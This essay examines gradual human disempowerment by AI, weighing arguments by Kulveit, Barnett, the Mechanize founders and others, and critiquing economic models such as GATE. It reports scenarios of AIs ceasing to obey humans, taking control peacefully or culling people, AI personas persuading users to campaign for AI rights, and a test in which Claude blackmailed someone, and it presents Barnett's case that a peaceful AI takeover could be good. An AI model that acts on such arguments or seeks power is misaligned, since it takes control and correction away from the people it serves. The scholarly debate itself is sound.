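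A rescuer may also be needed only temporarily. For example, Davidson's plan to give everyone investments would reduce the burden on the state but not remove it.

Critics, too, can evade objections by moving on to another institution whenever someone shows that one would keep working. One commenter asked for a single story, plausible at every step, that ended with AIs in charge instead of shareholders or dictators. The commenter asked how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods.

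Another reader called the argument "indefinite pessimism", meaning that it gives a reason to expect trouble but doesn't specify what kind. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can likewise expect to lose without knowing how, because grandmasters have beaten many beginners. No society has yet automated all its work, so a concrete story of how things would go wrong matters more here.

### Would people resist?

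In his August 2026 paper, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out serious opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only in passing and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it.

He gives examples of people who resisted new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Screenwriters went on strike for limits on AI in 2023, and opponents of AI have tried to sabotage it by corrupting its training data. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers.

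Jedlička imagines societies splitting into "AI-loyalists", who depend on the AI industry for their living, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence. Personal relationships with AIs could draw people to either side. Some people might grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others might rebel because they felt that AIs were telling them how to live. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's government keeps tighter control of its companies, and the United States regulates AI more lightly.

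He introduces the term "social singularity" for a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society so much that they change how the technology develops. If enough people believed that AI would soon make them powerless, they might force governments to restrict it, and the restrictions would prevent what they had predicted.

Jedlička makes a good case that Kulveit and colleagues pay too little attention to conflict, but not that resistance would succeed. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power. He also says that the gradual disempowerment scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He lists forces that could push in different directions, but doesn't estimate their strength or say when each would prevail. The timing of resistance would probably matter, because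 a strike is most powerful while employers still need the strikers, and the worst losses might come only after employers stop needing them.

### Is full automation avoidable?

If full automation is inevitable, resistance can only delay it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will still reach the bottom. They point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process now used worldwide to smelt aluminum. Separate civilizations have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found that the Aztecs, too, had irrigation, cities with street grids and officials who administered taxes.

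The founders accept that countries can give up a technology when something else works about as well. The United States could restrict nuclear power because it had coal, gas and other sources of energy. But many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to prevent it, because nothing else was nearly as powerful. The founders treat human cloning as an exception, but say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage. Full automation would give an advantage much sooner. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms in the time it takes a person with a vacuum cleaner to clean one.

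Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people have more choice than this. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. Drago thinks they could do the same for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He also suggests AIs that each serve one person and specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

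Drago expects workers to pay for tools that keep them employable, and thinks companies with millions of individual customers could improve such tools quickly. He also finds it odd that Mechanize tries to recruit engineers to bring about something it considers inevitable. Drago has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing personal AIs.

Drago's examples show that people can change the order in which technologies arrive and how quickly they do. It is harder to show that AI that needs a human helper could stay competitive with AI that doesn't. Electricity from a solar panel runs the same machines as electricity from coal, but a human helper has to be paid and slows the work down. Drago accepts that AI with a human helper may not match the cost of full automation on every task forever. He also thinks people need to act soon, while they still earn enough to be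 valuable customers.

The founders' example of nuclear weapons also gives some support to the other side. Agreements and pressure have limited the spread of even this technology, although they haven't stopped it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and several others that could build them have chosen not to.

If the founders are right about competition, a few leaders are less likely to coordinate to stay in control, as Davidson hopes they would. Governments that couldn't agree to delay a technology might also fail to agree on limits to what it decides. But an agreement on limits could be much easier to keep, because a country whose AIs were well aligned might lose very little by keeping the right to overrule them, whereas one that refused to automate would give up enormous wealth.

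## Would a peaceful loss of human control be bad?

Some people who expect AIs to end up running the economy don't think this would be a disaster. Barnett has argued this at the greatest length. He accepts that people could gradually lose most of their power to AIs, but he thinks the result could be good if it happened peacefully. He therefore disagrees with the critics partly about what will happen and partly about morality.

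### What Barnett wrote in 2023 and 2025

In October 2025, Barnett and the other Mechanize founders ended their essay on the inevitability of full automation by arguing that automation was also desirable. They expected it to bring cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They didn't discuss who would be in charge afterwards. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit called the essay an example of how smart people persuade themselves that they are heroes while doing evil, and contrasted it with a 2023 comment by Barnett.

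In that comment, Barnett described how he thought AI was most likely to go wrong. Within one to ten years, robots and AIs go from producing 10% of economic output to producing nearly all of it. People retire because their work is no longer worth much, and they hand real power to AIs while keeping the official titles. At first almost all the AIs are content to work for people, although their values differ slightly from what people want. Those values then drift until the AIs decide to stop listening to humans and follow other rules, and humanity loses its power or dies out.

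Barnett called a peaceful loss of human control "somewhat likely" and "very bad". He wasn't sure what to do about it, because it could happen with nearly perfect alignment and no deception. His main reason for hope was that people could use AI to foresee the problem and ask AI for advice on how to respond.

Kulveit thought Barnett had moved from fearing this outcome to wanting to hasten it. Barnett replied that his views had changed, but by less than that. He still largely agreed with the 2023 comment and regretted only that it had failed to distinguish violent from peaceful disempowerment. He considers it wrong for AIs to take power by force, but thinks it will probably be "morally good, or at least morally neutral" if people willingly transfer power to them through legal and economic processes. He also quoted another of his 2023 comments, in which he said that "a peaceful AI takeover would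 be good". "Takeover" there included cases where AIs gain legal rights and people hire them to run society.

The second comment shows that Barnett already drew this distinction in 2023. But the scenario he called very bad is hard to classify, because he didn't say whether the AIs broke any laws when they stopped listening. His two positions are consistent if the AIs did break laws, but otherwise he now judges a lawful loss of control more favorably than he used to. His practical conclusion has changed more clearly. By 2025 he wanted to speed up AI development, because he thought it could save billions of lives and that a pause would do little to prevent a violent outcome.

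### The moral case

When Barnett set out his full argument in January 2025, he defined peaceful disempowerment as a large fall in humanity's share of wealth, status and decision-making that happens without major violence or catastrophe and leaves people and AIs cooperating. He excludes outcomes in which AIs heat the atmosphere until people die, steal humanity's wealth, or subvert politics until people have no rights, even if nobody fights. His definition therefore covers relative disempowerment but excludes much of the absolute kind. In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he had already complained that the word "disempowerment" was too vague, because it could describe people who received less than 1% of the world's income but lived very well.

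Barnett starts from the claim that the world is not zero-sum, so people could grow richer even as their share of the world's wealth shrank. He compares them to Europe's aristocrats, many of whom stayed rich or became richer as industrialization ended their class's dominance.

The next step in the argument is that AIs may have interests that matter morally. Barnett leans toward preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of all beings that have them. On this view, an AI with complex and coherent preferences matters even if it feels no pleasure or pain. Barnett also expects advanced AIs to be conscious. Many animals seem to be conscious, which suggests to him that consciousness is useful and might also arise in AIs that perceive and plan as animals do.

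Finally, Barnett argues that favoring biological minds as such is arbitrary. Society lets children grow up and use their freedom to become powerful, so he sees no reason to refuse the same freedom to an AI with a similar mind just because it isn't biological. He imagines a program to engineer humans who exist only to serve their parents. If one developed a harmless interest of their own, such as collecting paperclips, the parents could replace or brainwash them. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks the usual goal of aligning AIs to human wishes is uncomfortably similar.

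Barnett had made the same point in July 2024, when he debated peaceful transfers of power with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), which analyzed when an AI would have reason to seek power. Barnett imagined robots that behaved and felt exactly like humans but were made of silicon. If they came to own most of the world's wealth lawfully, he saw no more reason to object than if some group of humans had done so. He argued that anyone who worries about a peaceful transfer to AIs should be able to say how it differs from the robot case. He didn't think a difference in values was enough, since China and the United States have different values too.

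Cotton-Barratt agreed that such robots, and various less humanlike AIs, should be free to grow rich. But he pointed out that people create them. If an oracle announced that the babies in one nursery would have enormous influence over the world, people should take special care over how those babies grew up. Similarly, those who build AIs are responsible for what the AIs come to value.

Another weakness of the comparison with children is that developers have far more influence over an AI's preferences than parents have over a child's. One commenter told Barnett that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would sign away any legal rights it had if Anthropic asked for them. Granting rights to AIs like this might not make them independent members of society.

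Even if AIs deserve freedom, it also doesn't follow that it would be fine for them to hold most of the power. The example of the engineered servants gives a strong reason not to mistreat AIs that have interests, but people could also avoid mistreating such AIs by creating few or none of them. A duty to create them would require a further premise, such as total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who exists and so can favor very large populations. Barnett raised this possibility in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* in February 2024 and asked why effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, hadn't embraced it. Kokotajlo replied that few of them were such pure utilitarians.

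### Would humans have stayed in charge anyway?

In the April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil questioned whether losing control of the future was the right thing to fear. He said he would be surprised if biological humans like us were still making all the important decisions in a million years, even if nobody ever developed AI. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that many fears about AI are really fears of rapid change. Besiroglu considered a peaceful shift much less worrying than a violent one. He added that faster change among humans would also alter whose values prevailed, because some groups would gain influence, such as people who saved more or took bigger risks.

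Patel answered that AI might change the world's direction, not just speed up changes that would have happened anyway. He also suggested that the pace of change could determine how many people alive at the time had any influence over it. Erdil agreed that the situation would look different if a sudden breakthrough gave one person's preferences enormous influence, but he doesn't expect one.

Erdil's point counts against anyone who wants humans to stay as they are and remain in charge forever, but Kulveit doesn't ask for that. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay on why people come to welcome humanity's replacement by AI, Kulveit accepts that a wiser future humanity might choose to hand over power. Kulveit objects to a handover that competition forces on people before they have had time to think. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt thought that a world driven largely by AIs would probably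 be desirable eventually, but didn't think people should be indifferent to which such world they created.

### Buying up the farmland

In the 2025 exchange on Kulveit's page, one commenter asked Barnett about a disaster in which nobody broke the law. In the commenter's scenario, AIs bought farmland and used it for something else, and within months or years many people could no longer provide for themselves.

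Barnett answered that it would be bad if AIs left a large fraction of humanity destitute and dying, and just as bad if humans did. But he thought this outcome unlikely, because automation would produce so much wealth that meeting everyone's material needs would probably be very easy. People could live on interest, dividends, asset sales, welfare, charity and help from their families. Some could also do jobs such as childcare, where customers may prefer a human.

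The commenter expected such jobs to employ very few of the people who need work, and thought society shouldn't aim for a situation in which more than 90% of people needed welfare or charity to survive and had lost their bargaining power. Another critic imagined AIs that outcompeted people fairly and came to own everything, including all rights to water, partly because nobody had cared enough to guarantee people a minimum. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz asked why AIs in control of the economy would preserve the public goods that humans need to survive.

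In the comments on Carlsmith, Cotton-Barratt gave an example that begins after a peaceful transfer of power. The AIs might decide that humans use too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means, and then cull them until only a small population remains in something like a nature reserve.

Barnett's answer about farmland shows that he judges a transfer of power both by whether it is lawful and by how people live afterwards. His view that peaceful disempowerment would probably be good therefore depends on a prediction that people would keep enough to live on.

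Great wealth makes this prediction more plausible, because meeting everyone's basic needs would take only a small share of it. But somebody would still have to choose to pay for people without enough investments to live on. The critics worry that governments would have less reason to do so once they no longer needed those people.

### Did people really agree?

Barnett describes peaceful disempowerment as a willing transfer, but a transfer can be lawful without being voluntary. Kokotajlo made this point to Barnett in another comment thread on Carlsmith's essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. AIs might spread an ideology that persuaded people to starve so that the robot economy could grow. Or they might bribe politicians to legalize heat pollution from robot factories, which would then multiply across the ocean floor until the oceans boiled.

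Barnett replied that he would call the second example violent and unlawful. Kokotajlo suggested replacing the bribes with legal lobbying, and noted that people don't usually describe pollution from coal companies as violence. Under Barnett's 2025 definition, lethal heating isn't peaceful, which resolves this dispute.

The first example is harder to answer. Barnett said it was very difficult to tell honest persuasion from propaganda about speculative futures, so he preferred to focus on violent or unlawful takeovers. But if nobody can tell them apart, nobody can be confident that people gave up their power willingly. This matters most if AIs can change what people want.

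Consent is also a problem even if no one is manipulated. Someone who hires an AI accountant because it is cheaper agrees to that purchase, but not to living in a society where people have no say, even if millions of similar purchases lead there. People could vote on the overall outcome in a referendum, but it would have to be held while governments still acted on the results.

Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, and warns against mistaking success at persuasion for moral progress. Some personas of ChatGPT's 4o model have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and later systems will be more persuasive. These objections apply most strongly to people who want AIs to replace humanity, and less directly to Barnett, who imagines people continuing to live comfortably alongside AIs.

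Kulveit also offers a possible psychological explanation for why these ideas spread. People who build AI know it could be dangerous but want to think of themselves as heroes, so they are drawn to theories that make humanity's replacement seem good or inevitable. Kulveit acknowledges that this doesn't show whether the theories are true. The explanation may not fit Barnett well, since one commenter recalled that Mechanize's founders held similar views long before they started the company.

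### A future without value

Barnett conceded to Cotton-Barratt in 2024 that AIs could stay peaceful and lawful and still produce a nearly worthless future. The AIs might build a civilization across many galaxies in which nobody was conscious, except perhaps a few humans on Earth. People sometimes call this a "Disneyland without children". Barnett considered this outcome unlikely and expected artificial life to be at least as rich and varied as life today.

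Guillaume Corlouer, replying to Barnett in 2025, thought it quite possible that AIs could have sophisticated abilities without any experiences. Without a working theory of consciousness, nobody can know. Barnett's argument from animals gives some reason to take AI consciousness seriously. But animals, unlike AIs, also share nerve cells and a long evolutionary history with humans, so an AI might do the same things by other means.

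Preference utilitarianism avoids this uncertainty by counting preferences whether or not the beings that have them feel anything. But it has a different problem when companies can create preferences. A developer could train a billion AIs to want whatever was already going to happen, and all of them would get what they wanted. If this seems worthless, satisfying preferences can't be all that matters.

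Even conscious AIs might pursue goals that most people would find pointless, such as calculating digits of pi. Barnett doubts this, because AIs learn from human writing and will probably share many human concepts. He is also unimpressed by how humans have used their power, citing factory farming. In April 2024 he wrote that, from an impartial point of view, privileging human values over AI values was "largely arbitrary and baseless". That argument is persuasive against assuming that human values must be better, but it gives less reason to think that whatever values AIs ended up with would be good enough.

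### If people later changed their minds

A generation that handed over power might be unable to get it back. In the February 2024 discussion of Barnett's thread, the commenter Emre Kaplan argued that AI would probably change the world irreversibly, so people should take time to learn first. Kaplan thought a 2% higher chance of an excellent future instead of a mediocre one mattered far more than reaching the excellent one ten years sooner.

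Suppose an excellent future is worth 1 unit a year and a mediocre one is worth v, and either would last T years. If a ten-year delay costs 10 units and raises the chance of the excellent future by p, it is worthwhile when

p(1 − v)T > 10.

With p = 0.02 and v = 0.5, T must be more than 1,000 years. The case for delay is therefore strong if we give full weight to distant generations, but much weaker if we care mainly about people alive now, many of whom might die waiting for better medicine. Barnett gives people alive today substantial weight, though he wouldn't cure aging if doing so raised the risk of extinction by something like 40 percentage points.

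Barnett also objected that the same reasoning would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. Another commenter answered that a delay might have been right if people could have used the time to learn something useful, and that a good outcome doesn't prove that caution beforehand was a mistake.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that people today can do much to improve the distant future. Besiroglu told Patel that this was harder than trying to improve today's world from the 1500s. Erdil also doubted that any set of values would become fixed for millions of years, since values change with circumstances. But humans could lose power permanently even if AIs' values never stopped changing, because control might pass from one group of AIs to another without returning to people.

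### Welfare, control and who counts

People who agree about what will happen can still disagree about whether a peaceful loss of human control would be bad. Their verdicts depend on their views about whether people would live well, whether AIs' interests count, and whether human control matters for its own sake.

| Would people live well? | Do AIs' interests count? | Does human control matter for its own sake? | Verdict |
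|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Good, and perhaps very good if the AIs flourish too |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A real loss, to weigh against the gains |
| Yes | No | No | Good for people, but AIs may use most resources for nothing of value |
| Yes | No | Yes | A serious loss, even if people are comfortable |
| No | Yes | Either answer | Terrible for people, and good overall only if the AIs' gains could outweigh that |
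| No | No | Either answer | A catastrophe |

Barnett's hopes fit the first row. Kulveit and colleagues would call a permanent loss of control an existential catastrophe even if people lived well. Barnett's answer about farmland suggests he wouldn't accept mass destitution just because AIs benefited from it.

The first and third questions are connected in practice. If people needed control to keep their standard of living, even someone who didn't value control for its own sake would have good reason to want it. A comfortable first century without control would be weak evidence that the next century would also be comfortable, because people could no longer respond if their treatment got worse.

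People may have to decide how much freedom to give AIs before they know whose interests count. More autonomy could be very good for conscious AIs, but if the AIs weren't conscious, people might give up power for nothing. Barnett recommends extending freedoms gradually because people have almost no experience with advanced AIs, whereas they have long experience of how children turn out. Faster AI development, which he also supports, would leave less time to gain that experience with AIs.

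## Do optimistic automation forecasts count this outcome?

Most optimistic automation forecasts don't count a peaceful loss of human control. Well-known writing on automation is mostly about how much the economy will produce, how fast it will grow or how people will divide the income, so readers who think such a loss would be terrible can learn little from it about how likely that is. The clearest exception is Patel's interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, in which Besiroglu described AIs peacefully coming to decide what happens in the world and thought this could be good for humans. Trammell and Patel also consider whether citizens could lose control of the state, and argue that they could prevent it.

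The table compares these two with four other works, including a computer model of the world economy that Epoch AI describes in *GATE* (2025).

| Work | What it measures or tests | Who owns the AIs? | Can AIs own or consume? | Does it rely on property rights? | Loss of control without a takeover | Key passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Output, consumption, investment and automation | No owners in the model | No | No, a planner allocates everything | Assumes it away | "a benevolent social planner aiming to maximize the net present value of consumption" |
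| Epoch AI's broad-automation essay | Where AI's economic value comes from | Implicitly, the firms that deploy them | Not discussed | Implicitly | Leaves it out | "automate whatever is being paid the most money in the current economy" |
| Restrepo's chapter | Output, wages and shares of income | Owners of computing power | No | Yes, implicitly | Leaves it out | "we own these other factors just as we own labor" |
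| Trammell and Patel's essay | Inequality among humans | Humans, including through trusts and foundations | No, AIs are capital | Yes, though governments can tax | Considers it briefly and judges it avoidable | "it should be feasible to retain democratic control of the state" |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's interview with Patel | Timelines, growth and living standards | Unclear, though humans own a lot of capital | AIs may receive almost all income | Yes, AIs keep to existing norms | Counts it and judges it acceptable | "much less of a thing to worry about" |
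| Barnett and colleagues' *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | The case that AI will kill everyone | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed | Leaves it out | "we will be able to observe problems, iterate, and course-correct" |

Not all of these authors are optimists. Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality unless governments prevent it.

### How GATE works

GATE stands for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model". Users enter their own assumptions in an online tool, which simulates the world economy. The model has three parts that feed into one another.

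The first part turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Twice as many chips running algorithms that are twice as efficient provide four times as much effective compute. The second part turns effective compute into automation. Training larger AIs increases the range of tasks they can do, and running them supplies "digital workers" for each task. If it takes 10 units of computing power to match one person at a task, 1,000 units supply 100 digital workers. The third part combines this work with capital and with resources in fixed supply, such as land, to produce output. Some of the output pays for more chips, research and other capital.

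GATE treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that AI can't do yet hold back the rest. The total amount of effective work is

T = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0,

where Tᵢ is how much of task i people and digital workers do between them. Suppose ρ is −1, people start out spread evenly across all tasks, and AI then does half the tasks in unlimited quantities. If the displaced workers all move to the other half, T quadruples. If they leave the workforce for good, it only doubles. When AI does 90% of the tasks, T rises a hundredfold in the first case and tenfold in the second. GATE offers only these two extremes.

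GATE's outputs include world output, consumption, the capital stock, the size of the largest AI training run, the fraction of tasks that AI does, and the amount of each kind of investment. They don't include prices, wages or interest rates, because the model has no markets. Instead, an imaginary planner makes every decision to maximize a representative household's satisfaction from consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work. Users can make the planner undervalue research or be uncertain about how far automation will go, but they can't remove the planner.

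### What GATE could not detect

GATE has only one kind of household, so its consumption figure is an average. Two worlds with the same average consumption would look the same in the model, even if eight billion people shared everything equally in one and a thousand people owned everything in the other. Even workers who permanently lose their jobs lose no income of their own in the model.

It would also miss a loss of human control. In GATE, all output goes either to human consumption or to investment, so there is no category for what AIs might spend on their own goals. Suppose the economy produces 100 units, of which people consume 75 and invest 25. Later it produces 10,000. People consume 750, and AIs put the other 9,250 into data centers that will never benefit people. In GATE's categories, consumption has risen tenfold and investment has reached 92.5% of output. This could look like a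 very patient society saving for its future. The difference would show only when the expected rise in consumption didn't happen, perhaps decades later.

GATE can't produce gradual disempowerment, because its planner invests only to increase human consumption. The model therefore assumes a very strong form of human control, in which someone with humanity's interests at heart directs the whole economy.

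Epoch AI lists GATE's missing markets as a significant limitation and suggests building a version with competing companies. That version could show wages falling as a share of income, but it would show a loss of control only if owners in the model could lose the ability to direct what they own. These omissions aren't flaws in a model for studying growth and investment, but it would be a mistake to treat the rising consumption in GATE as evidence that people will stay in charge.

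### Owners, police and voters

The broad-automation essay has a similar gap. Epoch AI expects job losses to change public opinion but doesn't consider whether the public could still get governments to act on that opinion.

Restrepo's model comes closer to the critics' concerns than his discussion of it does. His examples of bottleneck work include decision making, national security and policing. Since machines eventually do all such work in the model, they would take over some of the jobs that now give people power over the state, but Restrepo doesn't discuss whose orders the machines would follow.

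The model depends on secure ownership, because the income from computing power goes to whoever owns it, but he doesn't list secure ownership among his premises. As remedies, he suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land. Both require a government still willing to act for people who no longer have much economic leverage.

Trammell and Patel respond to the argument that people lose political power once the economy stops needing them. They point out that people can also have power because they could do a lot of damage. AI might spread that ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They hope people could keep enough power to demand a say in the laws without being able to cause a global catastrophe. They compare this to how people go to the gym to stay fit now that their jobs no longer keep them fit.

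A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author objected in a comment that biological weapons mainly threaten humans. A state that ran on machines would have less to fear from them, and a state that did fear them would have a reason to want fewer people moving around freely. This seems right, since being able to kill one's neighbors gives a person little leverage over a data center. The gym comparison shows that people can deliberately maintain something they used to get from work, but Trammell and Patel don't say how people could do the same for political power.

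In the interview, Erdil said that wages would eventually fall but that by then humans would own "enormous amounts of capital". He had also suggested that AIs might receive almost all the income. Both could be true. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans received 1% of its income, they would have ten times as much as the whole world earns now, but AIs could still decide how to use nearly all the rest.

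Erdil and Besiroglu don't put a value on human control in their case for moving quickly. Besiroglu guessed that bringing automation forward by a year might be worth tens of trillions of dollars in consumption. Erdil added that 100 million or more people might die for each year of delay, and that some estimates value a life at $10 million. Multiplying the two gives $1 quadrillion a year. Leaving human control out of this calculation is reasonable if it has no value of its own.

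But Erdil also gave a practical reason to value control. He thought competition between distant civilizations might one day cause a lot of suffering, and suggested building up the capacity to intervene if it did. He generally preferred flexibility and better institutions to detailed plans. People can rely on flexibility only if they can still change course, so even on Erdil's view, a permanent loss of control has a downside that his calculation omits.

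### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that AIs trained with methods like today's would develop goals very different from ours and, once powerful enough, would kill us as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues replied that November with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

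Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that the book offers almost no evidence. Its online appendix lists cases of AIs behaving badly, such as Claude blackmailing someone in a test and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They call these failings recognizably human, not alien. They also reject the suggestion that friendly AIs may be hiding their real goals, because the same reasoning could apply to anyone. Without specific evidence, for example, nobody should believe that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office.

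Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave humans tastes nobody could have predicted, such as a love of ice cream. The Mechanize founders think this is a poor comparison because evolution acts on genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life, while training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like human learning. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too.

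These arguments are about what AIs will want, so they have little bearing on gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AIs wanted only to do their jobs. If the founders are right that AIs have become far more controllable, companies have more reason to replace people with them.

Their argument about trial and error is more relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one chance to align an AI that could kill them. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will gain power gradually, so people can find and fix problems along the way, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They use Microsoft as an example of something between a simple tool and an unstoppable force, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world.

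This works well when a product has a fault that its users notice and its maker wants to fix. Gradual disempowerment may not involve such a fault. If an insurer's AI handles claims cheaply and accurately, the insurer has nothing to repair, even though its former staff have lost their leverage. Changing course would then be up to voters, courts and regulators, whose power might be shrinking too. Microsoft also needs human employees and customers, which makes it easier to restrain. A company that needed neither would be a better test of the founders' argument.

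In their essay, Barnett and colleagues object to theories that can explain any outcome afterwards but don't predict any beforehand. Kulveit and colleagues, as critics, should meet the same standard, and could do so by saying what would count against their theory. For example, if labor's share of income fell by half in several democracies and their governments remained just as responsive to voters, that would be strong evidence against it.

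### Kulveit's questions for economists

In February 2026, Kulveit argued that most economic modeling of a world with advanced AI is irrelevant or misleading. An economic model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The math is usually right, so the important step is choosing what to include. Economists have learned to make that choice for economies run by humans, and they may leave out the things that AI would change.

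Kulveit wants modelers to say whether the AIs in their models are agents, how the models treat consumption by AIs, whether AIs own capital, and what system of government would fit the economy they describe. The division between labor and capital shows why these questions matter. A tractor is clearly capital, since it makes few decisions and can't learn a new job. But an AI might learn and make decisions like a worker while companies copied and owned it like a machine. The division was already unclear in slave economies, where owners treated enslaved workers as property.

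The boundaries of companies could also blur. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because organizing work internally is sometimes cheaper than buying it on the market. AI could make both much cheaper, so nobody can be sure how large companies would become, or whether "company" would still be a useful category.

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz applies a similar test to Trammell and Patel's essay and lists their implicit assumptions. These include humans surviving and thriving, remaining the main owners of capital, making sensible decisions although AIs vastly outthink them, and keeping their property however much they own. Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows if all these assumptions hold, but doubts that they will, and also finds it odd that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts, but not AIs, as a growing owner of capital.

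### Does the 0.6% calculation work?

To show how quickly such assumptions add up, Kulveit imagines an analysis that ignores ten considerations, each of which could reverse its result. If the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. The arithmetic is correct if the ten are independent, but they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the transition to AI is orderly, in which case each assumption has a 90% chance of holding, and a 50% chance that it is chaotic, in which case each has a 30% chance. Each is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 17%. If they always stood or fell together, it would be 60%.

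Dependence between assumptions can also lower the chance that they all hold. Kulveit notes that some economists rely on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable while also assuming that AIs are easy to copy. These assumptions conflict, so the chance that both hold may be close to zero.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter thought six of the objections to Trammell and Patel's essay could be reduced to two, that AIs might be misaligned and that law, markets or democracy might break down. Two independent assumptions that are each 60% likely to hold have a 36% chance of both holding. Kulveit replied that this summary left out the question of whom AIs are aligned to. For example, AIs could run a philanthropist's science foundation exactly as its founder had asked and still leave no living person in charge of the money.

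A false assumption also doesn't always change the result. If each of the ten has a 40% chance of being false, but a false one overturns the conclusion only a fifth of the time, the conclusion survives in

(1 − 0.4 × 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

of cases. And if each false assumption really did reverse a yes-or-no answer, two of them would cancel out. With ten independent assumptions, the answer would then be right almost exactly half the time. That supports Kulveit's practical point, since a forecast that does no better than a coin toss is useless. But it also shows that 0.6% is the chance that every assumption holds, not the chance that the conclusion is true.

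The same arithmetic would make the critics' own argument look unlikely. The argument for gradual disempowerment has seven empirical claims and predictions before its final definition. If each were independent and 60% likely, the chance that all seven are true would be only 2.8%. That would be a bad reason to dismiss the argument, because several of the claims support one another and the conclusion could be true even if one of them were false.

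Kulveit later made rougher estimates for two real examples, giving the central assumptions of Trammell and Patel's essay perhaps a 1 in 100 chance of holding, and those of a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu perhaps 1 in 1,000. These are personal judgments, but they are more useful than the ten imaginary assumptions because other people can dispute them case by case.

### In defense of narrow models

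In work on labor's share of income, Albrecht responds to Trammell and Patel by starting with a standard growth model and asking which assumptions their conclusions require. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Albrecht admits to no good intuition for what will happen across galaxies in a thousand years, so "building from the basics seems reasonable". A simple model can at least show which assumption a conclusion depends on. Albrecht's showed how much depends on whether machines can replace people in every task.

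Mowshowitz also quotes Krier, who warns that long-range predictions about AI rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result. This applies to disempowerment scenarios as much as to economic models. Adding more politics and psychology to a forecast adds more ways for it to be wrong.

Kulveit accepts narrow models as long as their authors say clearly where the models apply, but objects to presenting one as a forecast of the whole future, often in summaries and social media posts that drop the caveats. Trammell and Patel's essay does a little of both. They write that they only want to explore what follows from the economist Thomas Piketty's model of inequality if AI brings about an economy that runs on capital. But in the subtitle they call Piketty "probably right about the future" and leave out that condition.

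### What a forecast would have to report

To cover gradual disempowerment, a forecast would need to separate what people own from what they actually direct. One way to do this is to estimate, for each kind of asset, the chance that its use would change if the humans with a claim to it ordered a change. If aᵢ is an asset's value and dᵢ is that chance, the share that humans direct is

D = Σaᵢdᵢ / Σaᵢ.

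In an invented economy, the result might look like this.

| Assets | Share of all wealth | Chance that a human order takes effect | Share that humans direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies whose owners can overrule their AI managers | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Companies whose shareholders rarely can | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Foundations that AIs run for dead founders | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 37% |

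Humans direct only 37% of the wealth here, but a forecast of legal ownership would show no problem because AIs own nothing. The second column of percentages would be hard to estimate. Regulators could run drills in which owners order an AI-run company to do something costly, such as pay out its profits, and check whether it complies. Counting how often people overrule AIs isn't enough, because people who never do so may be satisfied or may have given up.

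Modelers could make a similar change to GATE by dividing output into four parts: human consumption, AIs' spending on their own goals, investment that humans direct, and investment that no human directs. They could then report human consumption plus human-directed investment as a share of total output. In the earlier example, where people consume 750 units out of 10,000 and AIs direct all the investment, that share would be 7.5%, down from 100%.

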